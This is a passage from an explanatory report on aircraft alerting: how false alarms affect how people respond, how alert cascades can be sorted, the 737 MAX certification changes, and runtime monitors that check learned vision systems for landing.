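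Response times for the group without an alarm come from the corresponding trials. Sensitivity measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, and higher is better.

As the theory predicts, students whose alarm often missed failures responded as fast as the group with a perfect alarm when it did sound. False alarms slowed the response to a quarter of that speed and left students worse at detecting failures than those with no alarm at all. The students who got false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were not simply ignoring the alarm. They seem to have checked the gauge each time before answering.

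False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. For students whose alarm gave false alarms, silence always meant that the gauge was in range, so they could have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. Yet their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. The group whose alarm missed failures averaged 182, but the difference between the two imperfect alarms was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms hurt performance more than missed failures did on the gauge task, but it does not show this for the joystick task.

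One explanation is that people notice a false alarm at once but may discover a miss late or never. False alarms would therefore do more to convince them that the whole system is unreliable. Another explanation is that the sounds were disruptive. The students with false alarms heard 72 alarms, and those with misses heard eight. Dixon and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right, or whether compliance and reliance come from separate mental processes.

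*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a different result for the second task. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but tracked better, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention. If so, false alerts interfere with flying mainly when pilots still feel obliged to check them, and pilots who stop checking fly better until a real alert comes.

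### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers get many more alerts than pilots, so researchers can study how controllers respond to real alerts outside the laboratory. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close to each other. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

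A comparison of only five facilities could have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect, and any differences in their traffic or staffing could also have hidden one. But the accuracy of the alerts does not easily explain the result, because slightly more than half were true, about the same share as in the students' false-alarm group (40 of 72 alarms).

The most important difference between the controllers and the students is probably what they knew before the alert. Controllers constantly watch the aircraft on radar, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert came on. An alert about two aircraft that a controller is already separating confirms what the controller knows, so how often the system is wrong matters little. The students had a second task and a gauge that took effort to read, so an alarm was much more useful to them and a false one did more harm.

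Controllers can also often see why an alert was false. Two aircraft may really be converging, but the computer may have no data showing that one is about to turn or level off. Such an alert still shows that the system works and that the situation is worth checking. The students' false alarms came at random, when nothing was wrong with the gauge, so the students could conclude only that the alarm was bad.

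The measurements also differ. False alarms delayed the students by about 1.3 seconds compared with a perfect alarm. A controller's response shows on a radar track only after the controller has spoken, the pilot has acted and the aircraft has begun to change course. A delay of about a second would be hard to detect in such data, so false alarms may slow controllers slightly too.

Some alerts are wrong much more often than those in either study. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at American centres that handle cruising traffic. Around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. The figures are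 therefore poor evidence on whether frequent nuisance alerts lead controllers to ignore real conflicts.

The most extreme figure comes from *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), in which experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of high-altitude traffic over West Africa and judged all but two to be false. That is about one false alert a day and one real one every five or six months. The paper warns that controllers could start to disregard alerts in general if frequent false ones share a sound with other alarms. It did not measure this effect, but Helios 522 shows how much confusion a shared sound can cause. The American finding of no cry-wolf effect, at 47% false alerts, is weak evidence about a system where 99% are false.

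A crew watching another aircraft through the window can judge a traffic alert for themselves, as the controllers could, but a crew with an engine fire warning may, like the students, have nothing else to go on. The LAPA and Helios pilots were in between. They had not noticed the problem before the alarm, but a look at the flap lever or the cabin altitude gauge would have shown them that it was real. An alarm that names the problem shows pilots what to check, so they don't have to guess how reliable the alarm is. Where no quick check exists, an alert could instead indicate how likely the hazard is.

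## Can a flight deck sort a flood of alerts for the crew?

Even alerts that identify a specific problem are hard to use when dozens come on at once, as on Qantas 32, because the pilots must also work out which are related and which to deal with first. Alerting logic can do part of that sorting, but every method designers use handles some failures badly.

### Five messages from one electrical failure

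Suppose an airliner has two electrical buses, A and B, which distribute power to its equipment. Bus B fails in cruise, and five messages appear within four seconds.

| Seconds after the failure | Message | Level |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel pump B low pressure | Caution |
| 2 | Hydraulic pump B low pressure | Caution |
| 2 | Probe heater B off | Caution |
| 3 | Bus B no power | Caution |
| 4 | Windscreen heater B off | Advisory |

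Only the bus has failed. The pumps and heaters are undamaged but have no power. The bus message appears fourth because its logic waits three seconds to rule out a brief voltage dip.

The simplest method is a fixed priority order, which pilots can learn and which always puts a fire warning above a pump fault. But suppose the manufacturer ranks the hydraulic pump first, then the fuel pump, the bus, the probe heater and the windscreen heater. The crew here would start with a hydraulic pump that they cannot restart without power. A fixed order also ignores context. The probe heater would be fourth on the list both in warm, clear air, where it can wait, and in icing conditions, where the crew could lose an airspeed reading without it.

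An inhibit could hold back all five messages during takeoff. If the bus failed at 100 feet, the crew could fly the first part of the climb undisturbed, but all five messages would appear together at 1,500 feet. An inhibit delays a cascade without sorting it, and it can hold back the one message the crew needed during the climb. It does nothing in cruise.

Designers can instead write one umbrella message, "electrical bus B lost", with a single checklist that covers the pumps and heaters. This works when a failure always produces the same pattern of messages. But if the fuel pump has a backup supply, only four of the five conditions occur. Logic that requires all five would leave the crew with four separate messages, and logic that accepts four might list a working fuel pump as lost. Designers cannot write an umbrella message for every pattern, because the number of combinations grows from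 31 (2⁵ − 1) with five messages to more than a billion with 30.

Suppressing the alerts that follow from a failure works better when the pattern of alerts is incomplete. The logic uses a table of the equipment on each electrical bus. Once it confirms that bus B is dead, it hides the low-pressure and heater messages from everything on that bus, so the crew see only the bus message.

Hiding messages this way can also hide a second fault. If hydraulic pump B is leaking too, its low-pressure message looks exactly like a result of the power loss, so the logic hides it. The crew may then count on getting the pump back when they restore power. Designers can reduce this risk by hiding only messages that the first fault fully explains. A dead bus causes low pressure but not a falling fluid level, so a low-fluid message should still appear. But the fluid sensor can't trigger that message if it also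 runs on bus B. Faults with separate causes rarely happen at the same time, but a burst engine can cut a power cable and a hydraulic pipe together.

### Working back from symptoms to a cause

Suppression works only if the logic has already identified the cause. If the aircraft had no voltage sensor on bus B, the pilots would get only the other four messages, and the logic would have to infer the cause from them.

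Suppose three explanations are possible. Bus B fails on 10 flights in a million. On 3 flights in a million, a fault in the unit that carries all four readings to the display makes sound equipment look dead. Four separate failures, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, would coincide on one flight in 10¹⁶. If the bus fault and the data fault always produce these four messages, the probability that the bus has failed is

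10 / (10 + 3) ≈ 77%.

The logic can safely dismiss the possibility of four separate failures. But a display that always named the bus as the cause would be wrong in about 23 of 100 such cascades. The crew might then switch off a healthy bus and stop pumps that had been working. The Qantas 32 crew similarly shut down a hydraulic system after debris had cut the wires carrying its readings.

If a cockpit light on bus B is still on, the bus has power and the data unit is probably at fault. A diagnostic display could therefore show both possible causes and the check that would tell them apart, although a crew struggling to control the aircraft may have no time for it. The calculation also covers only the causes that designers have listed. If debris has cut wires in several places, the true cause may not be on the list, and the logic will still rank one of the listed causes as most likely.

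### Where alerting failed in 46 events

Accident records give some idea of how often better sorting would have helped. Mumaw's 2017 NASA paper, *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, started from 139 accidents and major incidents, nearly all between 2002 and 2014. Mumaw selected 64, favouring large aircraft from Boeing, Airbus and McDonnell Douglas, and had analysed 46 when he wrote the paper. Alerting had failed in some way in 42 of the 46.

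Some events involved two hazards, such as low airspeed followed by a stall, so the 42 events produced 54 alerting failures.

| What went wrong | Failures | Most common case |
|---|---:|---|
| No alert, or one that malfunctioned | 17 | Low airspeed (8) |
| The crew did not detect the alert | 11 | Ground proximity (5) |
| The crew did not understand it | 6 | Ground proximity (3) |
| The crew chose the wrong action | 16 | Approach to a stall (9) |
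| The crew gave it too low a priority | 0 | – |
| The crew carried out the response badly | 4 | Approach to a stall (4) |

Sorting alerts cannot help when there is no alert. It is most relevant to the 22 failures in which the crew misunderstood the alert or chose the wrong action. In nine of those, the crew responded wrongly to a stick shaker, which calls for one standard response. Some of those pilots had little or no training in that response.

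The zero for priority is surprising because the NTSB later cited this paper to support showing crews which actions come first. But the zero is weak evidence that priority doesn't matter. Mumaw worked from accident reports and generally put each hazard in one category, so a pilot who pulled the wrong way because other alerts had distracted him would probably count as having chosen the wrong action. The sample also ends before the 737 MAX accidents, and it includes only flights that went badly, so it can't show how often alerts work.

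According to the paper's history of alerting, Boeing moved system alerts to one central display in the early 1980s, on the 757 and 767, because there were too many of them. The display covered only failures of equipment such as hydraulics and electrics. Manufacturers added alerts for stalls, low speed, steep bank and terrain one at a time, each with its own mix of voices, sounds and lights, even though they all require the pilot to move the controls. Mumaw attributes this largely to a belief that pilots monitored the flight path effectively. The 737 did not get a light to distinguish its cabin altitude horn from the takeoff warning until 2011, six years after the Helios 522 crash.

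To test whether sorting helps, researchers would have to give crews the same failures with sorted and unsorted alerts and compare their responses. In Mumaw's experience, certification depends much more on pilots' opinions than on experiments, and reviewers put a lot of weight on whether an alert exists at all.

### What the NTSB asked for

Two of the NTSB's seven recommendations after the MAX accidents concern sorting alerts. In A-19-15, the NTSB asks the FAA to work with industry and human-factors experts to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them better. In A-19-16, it asks the FAA to require such tools on transport aircraft once the standards exist.

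Alert cascades were an old problem. In 1996 an FAA team, later cited by the NTSB, warned that secondary alerts on some aircraft made it hard for crews to identify the primary failure. After Air France 447, the BEA made a recommendation to EASA on a dedicated warning. It was closed in February 2019 with a response classed as only "partially adequate".

A-19-15 covers both direct and indirect indications, so a tool for the MAX would have had to account for the moving trim wheel and the heavy control column as well as the messages and the stick shaker. That is harder than grouping messages on a display, because the logic would need data on what the pilots can feel and see.

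Sumwalt (2019), then the NTSB's chairman, told a Senate committee in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that the Indonesian investigators had repeated all seven recommendations in their final report. Seven years later, it is unclear whether the FAA has completed the standards or how the NTSB rates its progress. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), which summarizes an FAA announcement, links changes on that aircraft to NTSB recommendations but doesn't identify which ones. Even so, changes to one family of aircraft would not satisfy A-19-16.

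### The 2020 law and its exemption

In December 2020, Congress separately passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the certification of airliners. The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* and the section after it contain two provisions related to alerts.

Since 27 December 2022, the provision on alerting has barred the FAA from certifying a new type of transport aircraft unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories. The system must also have functions that help the crew prioritise corrective actions and respond to system failures. The law does not specify how well those functions must work or require them to identify a common cause. A ranked list linked to checklists might be enough, even if the crew had to work out for themselves that five messages came from one electrical bus.

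The other provision will require manufacturers to base their assumptions about how fast pilots respond on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and to take account of scientific consensus. It addresses the kind of assumption Boeing made about MCAS, but applies only after the FAA has issued regulations to implement it.

Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest MAX models, when the alerting deadline approached. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Boeing had warned it might scrap both programmes. Boeing wanted every MAX to keep the same alerting system, a version of the one on the first 737s. Pilot unions disagreed with each other about whether that was wise.

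A reasonable argument for keeping the systems the same is that pilots who move between MAX models can keep the same habits. But that argument would apply to every later version of an old aircraft, so its alerting might never improve. Congress compromised in December 2022. It exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, and in return required two changes on every MAX. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, Boeing must pay for them.

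### Stopping the MAX cascade at its source

The two changes are a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a way to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, though the FAA may accept equivalents. Aviation Week describes the angle-of-attack system as a third source of data. AVweb calls it a third sensor, but "synthetic" implies that computers calculate the value from other measurements instead of reading it from another vane.

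Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should, and gives three examples:

- As the aircraft lifts off, the vane should briefly turn to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should read close to zero.
- If a bird hits the vane, it may jump to a very high angle while its heater loses electric current.

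When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. An "AOA FAIL" alert on the pilots' main displays shows whether the left or right vane failed. Blocking or replacing the data prevents other alerts instead of sorting them, because the false angle no longer reaches the systems that would each have produced one.

Judging by the accident reports, the monitors should have caught both failures. The Ethiopian vane's sudden jump and apparent heater failure match the bird-strike check. The Lion Air vane read far too high throughout, so it should have failed the check that the reading is near zero. The new alert would also have shown the crew which vane was wrong, which AOA DISAGREE does not.

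Boeing says its engineers searched several million 737 flight records and that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging, but Boeing does not say how many failures there were or how many healthy vanes the monitors would have rejected. False rejections matter because Air France 447 lost its stall warning when a validity check discarded correct angle-of-attack readings. If the engineers used the same failures to design the monitors, the result is also weaker evidence than a test on new failures would be. Boeing's test pilots inserted failures during flights and got the right indications each time, but the company reports no measurements of how airline crews perform with the new system.

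The switch is for failures that the monitors don't catch. Canada's regulator demanded a way to stop a nuisance stick shaker because the noise and vibration made it harder to fly safely. But a pilot could also silence a real stall warning by mistake, so the switch is most useful when another indication, such as AOA FAIL, has already shown that the warning is false. In those cases, the monitors should have prevented the shaking.

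### Certification and retrofit in late 2026

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and said that day that its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work in areas including flight crew alerting (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* calls the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, but the 2022 amendment exempted it from the alerting requirement.

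The MAX 10's approval triggered two deadlines for the rest of the MAX family. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without the two changes, and from October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026. Airlines would have to modify about 70 a month to finish those in three years, and any aircraft delivered without the changes before October 2027 would add to the total. According to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the agency has to evaluate and approve the changes on the other MAX models, make sure Boeing sends airlines the instructions in time, and check that operators modify US-registered aircraft before the deadline. Many MAX aircraft are registered elsewhere, so their retrofit will also depend on foreign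 regulators. AVweb reports that the Canadian and European authorities were requiring the same two changes.

Even after the retrofit, the MAX will not have general logic for sorting alerts. An electrical failure like the hypothetical one would still light separate lamps on separate panels.

### Could a learned assistant do the sorting?

A learned system, perhaps a language model, could in principle read the active alerts, summarise them in a sentence and find the right procedure. It might handle combinations of alerts for which nobody had written an umbrella message. But as of late October 2026, there appears to be no published trial of airline crews using such an assistant during a multiple failure, and so no measured error rate for that use.

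The assistant could make the same mistakes as hand-written logic. A summary that leaves out the leaking hydraulic pump hides a second fault just as suppression does, and a confident explanation of the wrong cause leads the crew to the wrong checklist. An omission in a learned system's summary is also much harder to trace than one caused by a suppression table, which engineers can inspect line by line to find the entry that hid a message.

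Testing would also need many cases. If an assistant makes no errors in *n* independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. One hundred faultless simulator sessions would show only that it picks the wrong procedure less than about 3% of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 different cascades without an error.

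They could generate that many cases on a computer, but only from models of how the aircraft fails. Such models would probably leave out the kind of damage Qantas 32 suffered, when a crew might need the assistant most. Crews would still have to fly some of the cases with deliberately wrong suggestions, because a computer test cannot measure how often pilots would notice a wrong diagnosis before acting on it.

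## How can a learned system detect that its output should not be trusted?

Pilots would be more likely to catch a learned system's mistakes if the system flagged them itself. Ordinary alerting logic uses validity checks to reject faulty sensor readings. Learned systems need similar checks on their inputs and outputs. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs while the system operates.

One kind of camera-based system that helps crews land uses a neural network to find the runway in each image and mark its four corners. The system then uses the runway's real size and location to calculate where the camera must be for the corners to appear at those points. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 use such systems with images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset made up mostly of synthetic views from Google Earth Studio.

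### Three reasons for doubt

The system may have low confidence in an output, for instance because haze blurs the far corners and the position could be 40 metres off. It may have failed or be outside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Ice on the lens would be a failure, and a night approach would be outside the ODD of a system designed for daylight. The system may also disagree with another source, for example if the camera puts the aircraft 65 metres to the left of where GPS does.

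Any of these three conditions can occur without the others, and no single method detects them all. A network can produce a confident position estimate from a night image it was not designed to process, or an uncertain one in perfect daylight. A disagreement between sources shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one, as with the AOA DISAGREE message on the 737 MAX.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
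|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How strongly the network's output indicates a runway | Badly placed corners |
| Predicted error | The likely size of the error on familiar images | Large errors on unfamiliar images |
| Ensemble | The spread between several networks' answers | Mistakes they all make |
| Out-of-distribution detector | How unlike the training data an image is | Errors on ordinary images |
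| ODD rules | Whether measured conditions are within stated limits | Conditions that no sensor measures |
| Independent channel | The difference from another source | Faults that affect both |

### Confidence and calibration

YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, gives each runway it finds a confidence score, which is the estimated probability that a box contains an object multiplied by the estimated probability that the object is a runway. The score doesn't measure how accurately the network has placed the corners, although the position depends on them. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) adds that such scores often overstate or understate the real uncertainty.

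A network can instead predict the likely error of each corner in pixels. Engineers then test its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the network gives a 90% range for each corner, 90% of those ranges should contain the true corner. Engineers also measure how narrow the ranges are, because a system that gave the same huge range for every image could pass the calibration test and still be useless for landing.

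Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained such a network on LARD. Its corner predictions were off by 0.8 pixels on average, and its predicted errors were nearly calibrated, though they needed to be about 20% larger. But the researchers split the images at random, so the network may have trained on other views of the runways in the validation set. Calibration could therefore be worse on new runways. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, avoided random splits because of this overlap.

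The shape of the error distribution also matters. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) added error estimates to networks that were already trained, without changing the points they predicted. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the best fit was a distribution with more large errors than a bell curve has. A bell curve fitted the runway errors in Valentin and colleagues' study well, but their 1,261 validation images are too few to show whether it still fits for errors that occur once in 100,000 images.

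Even well-calibrated estimates apply only to images like those used to develop them. On an unfamiliar image, the network can be badly wrong and still predict a small error. *GURU* (2026) makes the same point about learned systems in general, citing earlier findings that uncertainty estimates become less reliable as data change. A low predicted error is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar image is safe to use.

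### Several networks, one set of training images

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. They should give similar answers on familiar images but may diverge on unfamiliar ones, where their training did not determine the answer. If all the networks count equally, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the combined estimate is

σ² = average of the predicted variances + variance of the estimates.

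Suppose five networks estimate the distance to the runway as 1,960, 1,980, 2,000, 2,020 and 2,040 metres, each with a predicted standard deviation of 10 metres. The average predicted variance is 100, and the disagreement among the five estimates adds a variance of 800. The combined standard deviation is therefore √900, or 30 metres, three times what each network predicted.

But networks that learned from the same images can make the same mistake. If no training image showed a snow-covered runway, all five might mark the same cleared taxiway as the runway, and their close agreement would make the wrong answer look reliable. An ensemble also takes several times as much computing as a single network, which is a burden for a system that must process many images a second.

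Comparing two different models has the same weakness. Suppose each is badly wrong on 1 image in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 image in a million. If a tenth of each model's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a gap in the training data, both are wrong on about 1 image in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Zouzou and colleagues trained YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on the same runway images and found no clear correlation between the two models' accuracy in placing bounding boxes. This is encouraging, but both models did well on most of the images, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would fail together in rare conditions. According to *GURU*, the main concern about common-cause failures in digital nuclear controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the usual defence is to use different designs. Different designs are not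 enough for learned systems trained on the same data.

### Conformal prediction with 999 images

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to calculate an error bound with a guarantee. It works with any trained network, but engineers need a separate set of calibration images with known answers. With 999 such images, for example, they can calculate a bound that holds for 99% of new ones.

1. They run the network on each calibration image and record its position error in metres. This is the image's calibration score.
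2. They sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990 and take the 990th smallest score.
4. If that score is 18 metres, the system reports each new position as accurate to within 18 metres.

If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 places: below the smallest score, between two neighbouring scores, or above the largest. In 990 of those places, the error is no larger than the 990th score. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the network is poor, although a poor network will have a large bound.

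The 99% figure is an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With any one set of 999 images, the bound would usually fail on between about 0.5% and 1.7% of new images. A stricter bound that holds for 99.999% of images requires at least 99,999 calibration images, and with exactly that many, it would equal the largest error among them.

Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction to enlarge the box around the runway until it was likely to contain the whole runway. They split the permitted error rate equally among the box's four sides and calculated a margin for each. With 999 images and a 99% target, each margin would be the 998th smallest score for that side.

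The target was for only 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway, and the test used a fifth of a set of 2,315 real and synthetic LARD images. The boxes contained it in 74% to 77% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Without the margins, both models scored about 97% or 98% on a standard accuracy measure, but only about 1% when a box also had to contain the whole runway. The method corrected a weakness, but about a quarter of the boxes still left out part of the runway, which is too many for a landing system. A stricter target would require larger margins.

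The same method can limit missed warnings. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor tested with 50 simulated flights that became unsafe. The share of these flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit. However, 50 examples cannot support a guaranteed miss rate below about 2%, and the guarantee does not limit false alerts. The warning was also designed to come a quarter of a second before the failure. Pilots in the real-flight hearing study took 0.8 seconds just to press a button, so such a warning would be more useful to an automatic system than to a pilot.

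### Why the guarantee lapses in unfamiliar fog

The guarantee applies to the average over all images, so easy images can offset hard ones. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 images are clear and 50 are foggy, and the error exceeds the bound on two clear images and eight foggy ones. The bound then holds for 99% of all images but only 84% of foggy ones. At an airport where half the images are foggy, it would hold for only about 92%.

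*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls below the target when harder cases become more common. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the coverage guarantee also failed for medical images once the mix of classes changed.

In the example, the calibration images at least included fog. If the aircraft meets a kind of fog that none of them showed, the images provide no basis for any percentage. The system would still report 18 metres, because the bound is calculated from past errors and does not change with the weather.

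Researchers have extended the method to changing conditions, but with weaker or narrower guarantees. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how to keep the target for kinds of change that engineers specify in advance, which would not cover unanticipated fog. Other versions adjust the bound during operation. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that when the change is unknown, these versions guarantee coverage only on average over the whole stream of data. A system could therefore meet its target over a year and still be wrong throughout an approach in fog.

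Detecting that conditions have changed doesn't show how much harm the change does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight prediction tasks on supply-chain data that spanned the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected the change in all eight, but their results had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage. Supply chains differ greatly from runways, but a fog detector could have the same problem.

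### Monitors that reject unusual images

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on runway detection. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against ODD rules, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and no more than 10 degrees of bank. The second, an out-of-distribution detector, rejected an image if its brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third compared values inside the network with those recorded when the network had been right.

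The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen in training. The researchers counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or marked something else. The network was wrong at a rate of 202 per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| ODD rules | 46 of 202 (23%) | 159 of 798 (20%) |
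| Out-of-distribution detector | 41 of 202 (20%) | 150 of 798 (19%) |
| Values inside the network | 40 of 202 (20%) | 66 of 798 (8%) |
| All three | 97 of 202 (48%) | 311 of 798 (39%) |

The ODD rules and the out-of-distribution detector rejected images the network got right almost as often as ones it got wrong, so they did little better than rejecting images at random. The monitor inside the network was more selective, but it missed four errors in five. Together, the monitors rejected about 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors.

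This is a harsh way to judge the ODD rules, which are meant to keep the system from operating outside the conditions it was designed for. Rejecting an image from outside those conditions may be right even if the network finds the runway. But a crew would still lose the system on many approaches where it was working, and Dario and colleagues conclude that its availability is too low for safety-critical use.

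They then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the images. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 293 of 1,000 images. The out-of-distribution detector rejected 281 of those, but it also rejected 666 of the 707 images the network got right. It had detected the fog, but the fog had not made the network wrong on most of the images it rejected. With a medium level of frosted blur, the detector caught only 60 of about 386 errors and rejected a larger share of the images the network got right than of those it got wrong.

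Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice. That makes sense for their system, whose operational design domain allows only clear daylight. The argument doesn't hold for a system meant to help crews land in poor visibility, because it would switch off when they needed it most.

The operational design domain (ODD) excluded fog, but the monitor checking the ODD rules could not detect the artificial fog because the dataset had no weather information. A written limit protects the crew only if the aircraft can measure the condition it refers to.

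### Checking the corners against the runway

Valentin and colleagues adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a check that satellite navigation receivers use. A GPS receiver with signals from more satellites than it needs can test whether all the signals fit one position. The camera system measures a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each of the four corners, giving eight measurements. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking.

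The monitor finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation. It divides each difference between the original and calculated corners by the predicted error, squares the results and adds them up, correcting for the part of the error that the fit absorbs. A large total means that no aircraft position fits all four corners well.

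This check can catch a confident error. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no viewpoint could fit both that end and the correctly placed near end. The researchers then simulated the same mistake on all their validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal images. They did not report a detection rate or test a range of smaller mistakes.

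The check depends on calibration. With two spare measurements, the probability that ordinary errors push the total above a threshold *t* is

P = e^(−t/2).

Setting *t* to about 23 gives one false rejection in 100,000 images. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, as they roughly were here, each total is 1.44 times too large and the rate rises to about one in 3,000. At 30 images a second, that is a false rejection about every 100 seconds instead of about once an hour. If the predicted errors are too large, there are fewer false rejections but more faults get through.

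Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extended the check to calculate how wrong the position could be when the corners pass. Their protection level is an error bound that holds with a chosen probability even if one corner has an undetected fault. In simplified form it is

PL = gλ + kσ.

Here λ is the largest inconsistency that the check might miss, and g is how far the worst such fault can shift the position per unit of inconsistency. The second term covers ordinary errors, where σ is their standard deviation and k is a multiplier set by the permitted risk. If the protection level exceeds the largest safe error for the operation, the system marks itself unavailable.

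In a simulation with a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, the protection level at two kilometres from the runway was more than 700 metres along the approach path and 24 to 52 metres sideways and vertically. It was larger along the path because the camera sees the runway almost head-on, so a change in distance moves the corners only slightly in the image. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the protection levels fell to less than 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. At one kilometre, increasing the number of points along the runway edges from four to 30 reduced the protection level along the path from over 400 metres to less than 26.

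These bounds assume a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 for each point, because nobody has measured the rate for networks of this kind. They also assume that faults at different points are independent, although fog could hide two corners at once. With four corners, the method can allow for only one fault at a time. The researchers have not yet tested it on real runway images.

The geometry check also cannot detect errors that shift all the corners together. If the network picks a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit perfectly and the system calculates a precise position relative to the wrong runway.

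### Comparing the camera with GPS

GPS could expose that mistake because it does not depend on the image. If the camera's sideways error has a standard deviation of 12 metres and GPS's is 5, and the two are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(12² + 5²) = 13 metres.

A gap of 65 metres is five standard deviations, so ordinary errors are unlikely to explain it. One source may be faulty, or the system may be using the wrong coordinates for the runway. The system needs a third source, such as a radio landing aid, to work out which.

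But one reason to carry a camera is as a backup when GPS fails or is jammed, so the comparison with GPS is unavailable just when the crew depends on the camera most. ODD rules can fail at the same time, since those of Dario and colleagues assume that a sensor like GPS supplies the aircraft's position. A monitor that has lost its input should therefore report that it cannot check the output, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval.

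### From a failed check to a fallback

Much of what researchers know about how a monitor can trigger a fallback comes from work on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera on the wing. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) modelled the system with a guard that stopped the aircraft after a set number of failed checks in a row. Waiting for several failures filters out fewer false rejections than one might expect, because successive images are so similar that one false rejection is likely to follow another.

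In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), an out-of-distribution detector monitored a simulated taxiing aircraft and could trigger a fallback. The combination avoided failures with few unnecessary interruptions. An aircraft on the ground can brake, but one on approach needs a fallback that keeps it flying safely without the camera.

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks a complex function that nobody can fully verify and switches to a simpler, verified one when necessary. The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers this for unmanned aircraft, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists editions from 2017 and 2021. But *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves learned. Engineers would then have to show that the monitor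 is trustworthy, the same problem they had with the original network. Geometry checks and ODD rules are easier to verify because people can inspect every step, but they catch only the faults that their designers anticipated.

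## When should a learned system's doubt become an alert to the crew?

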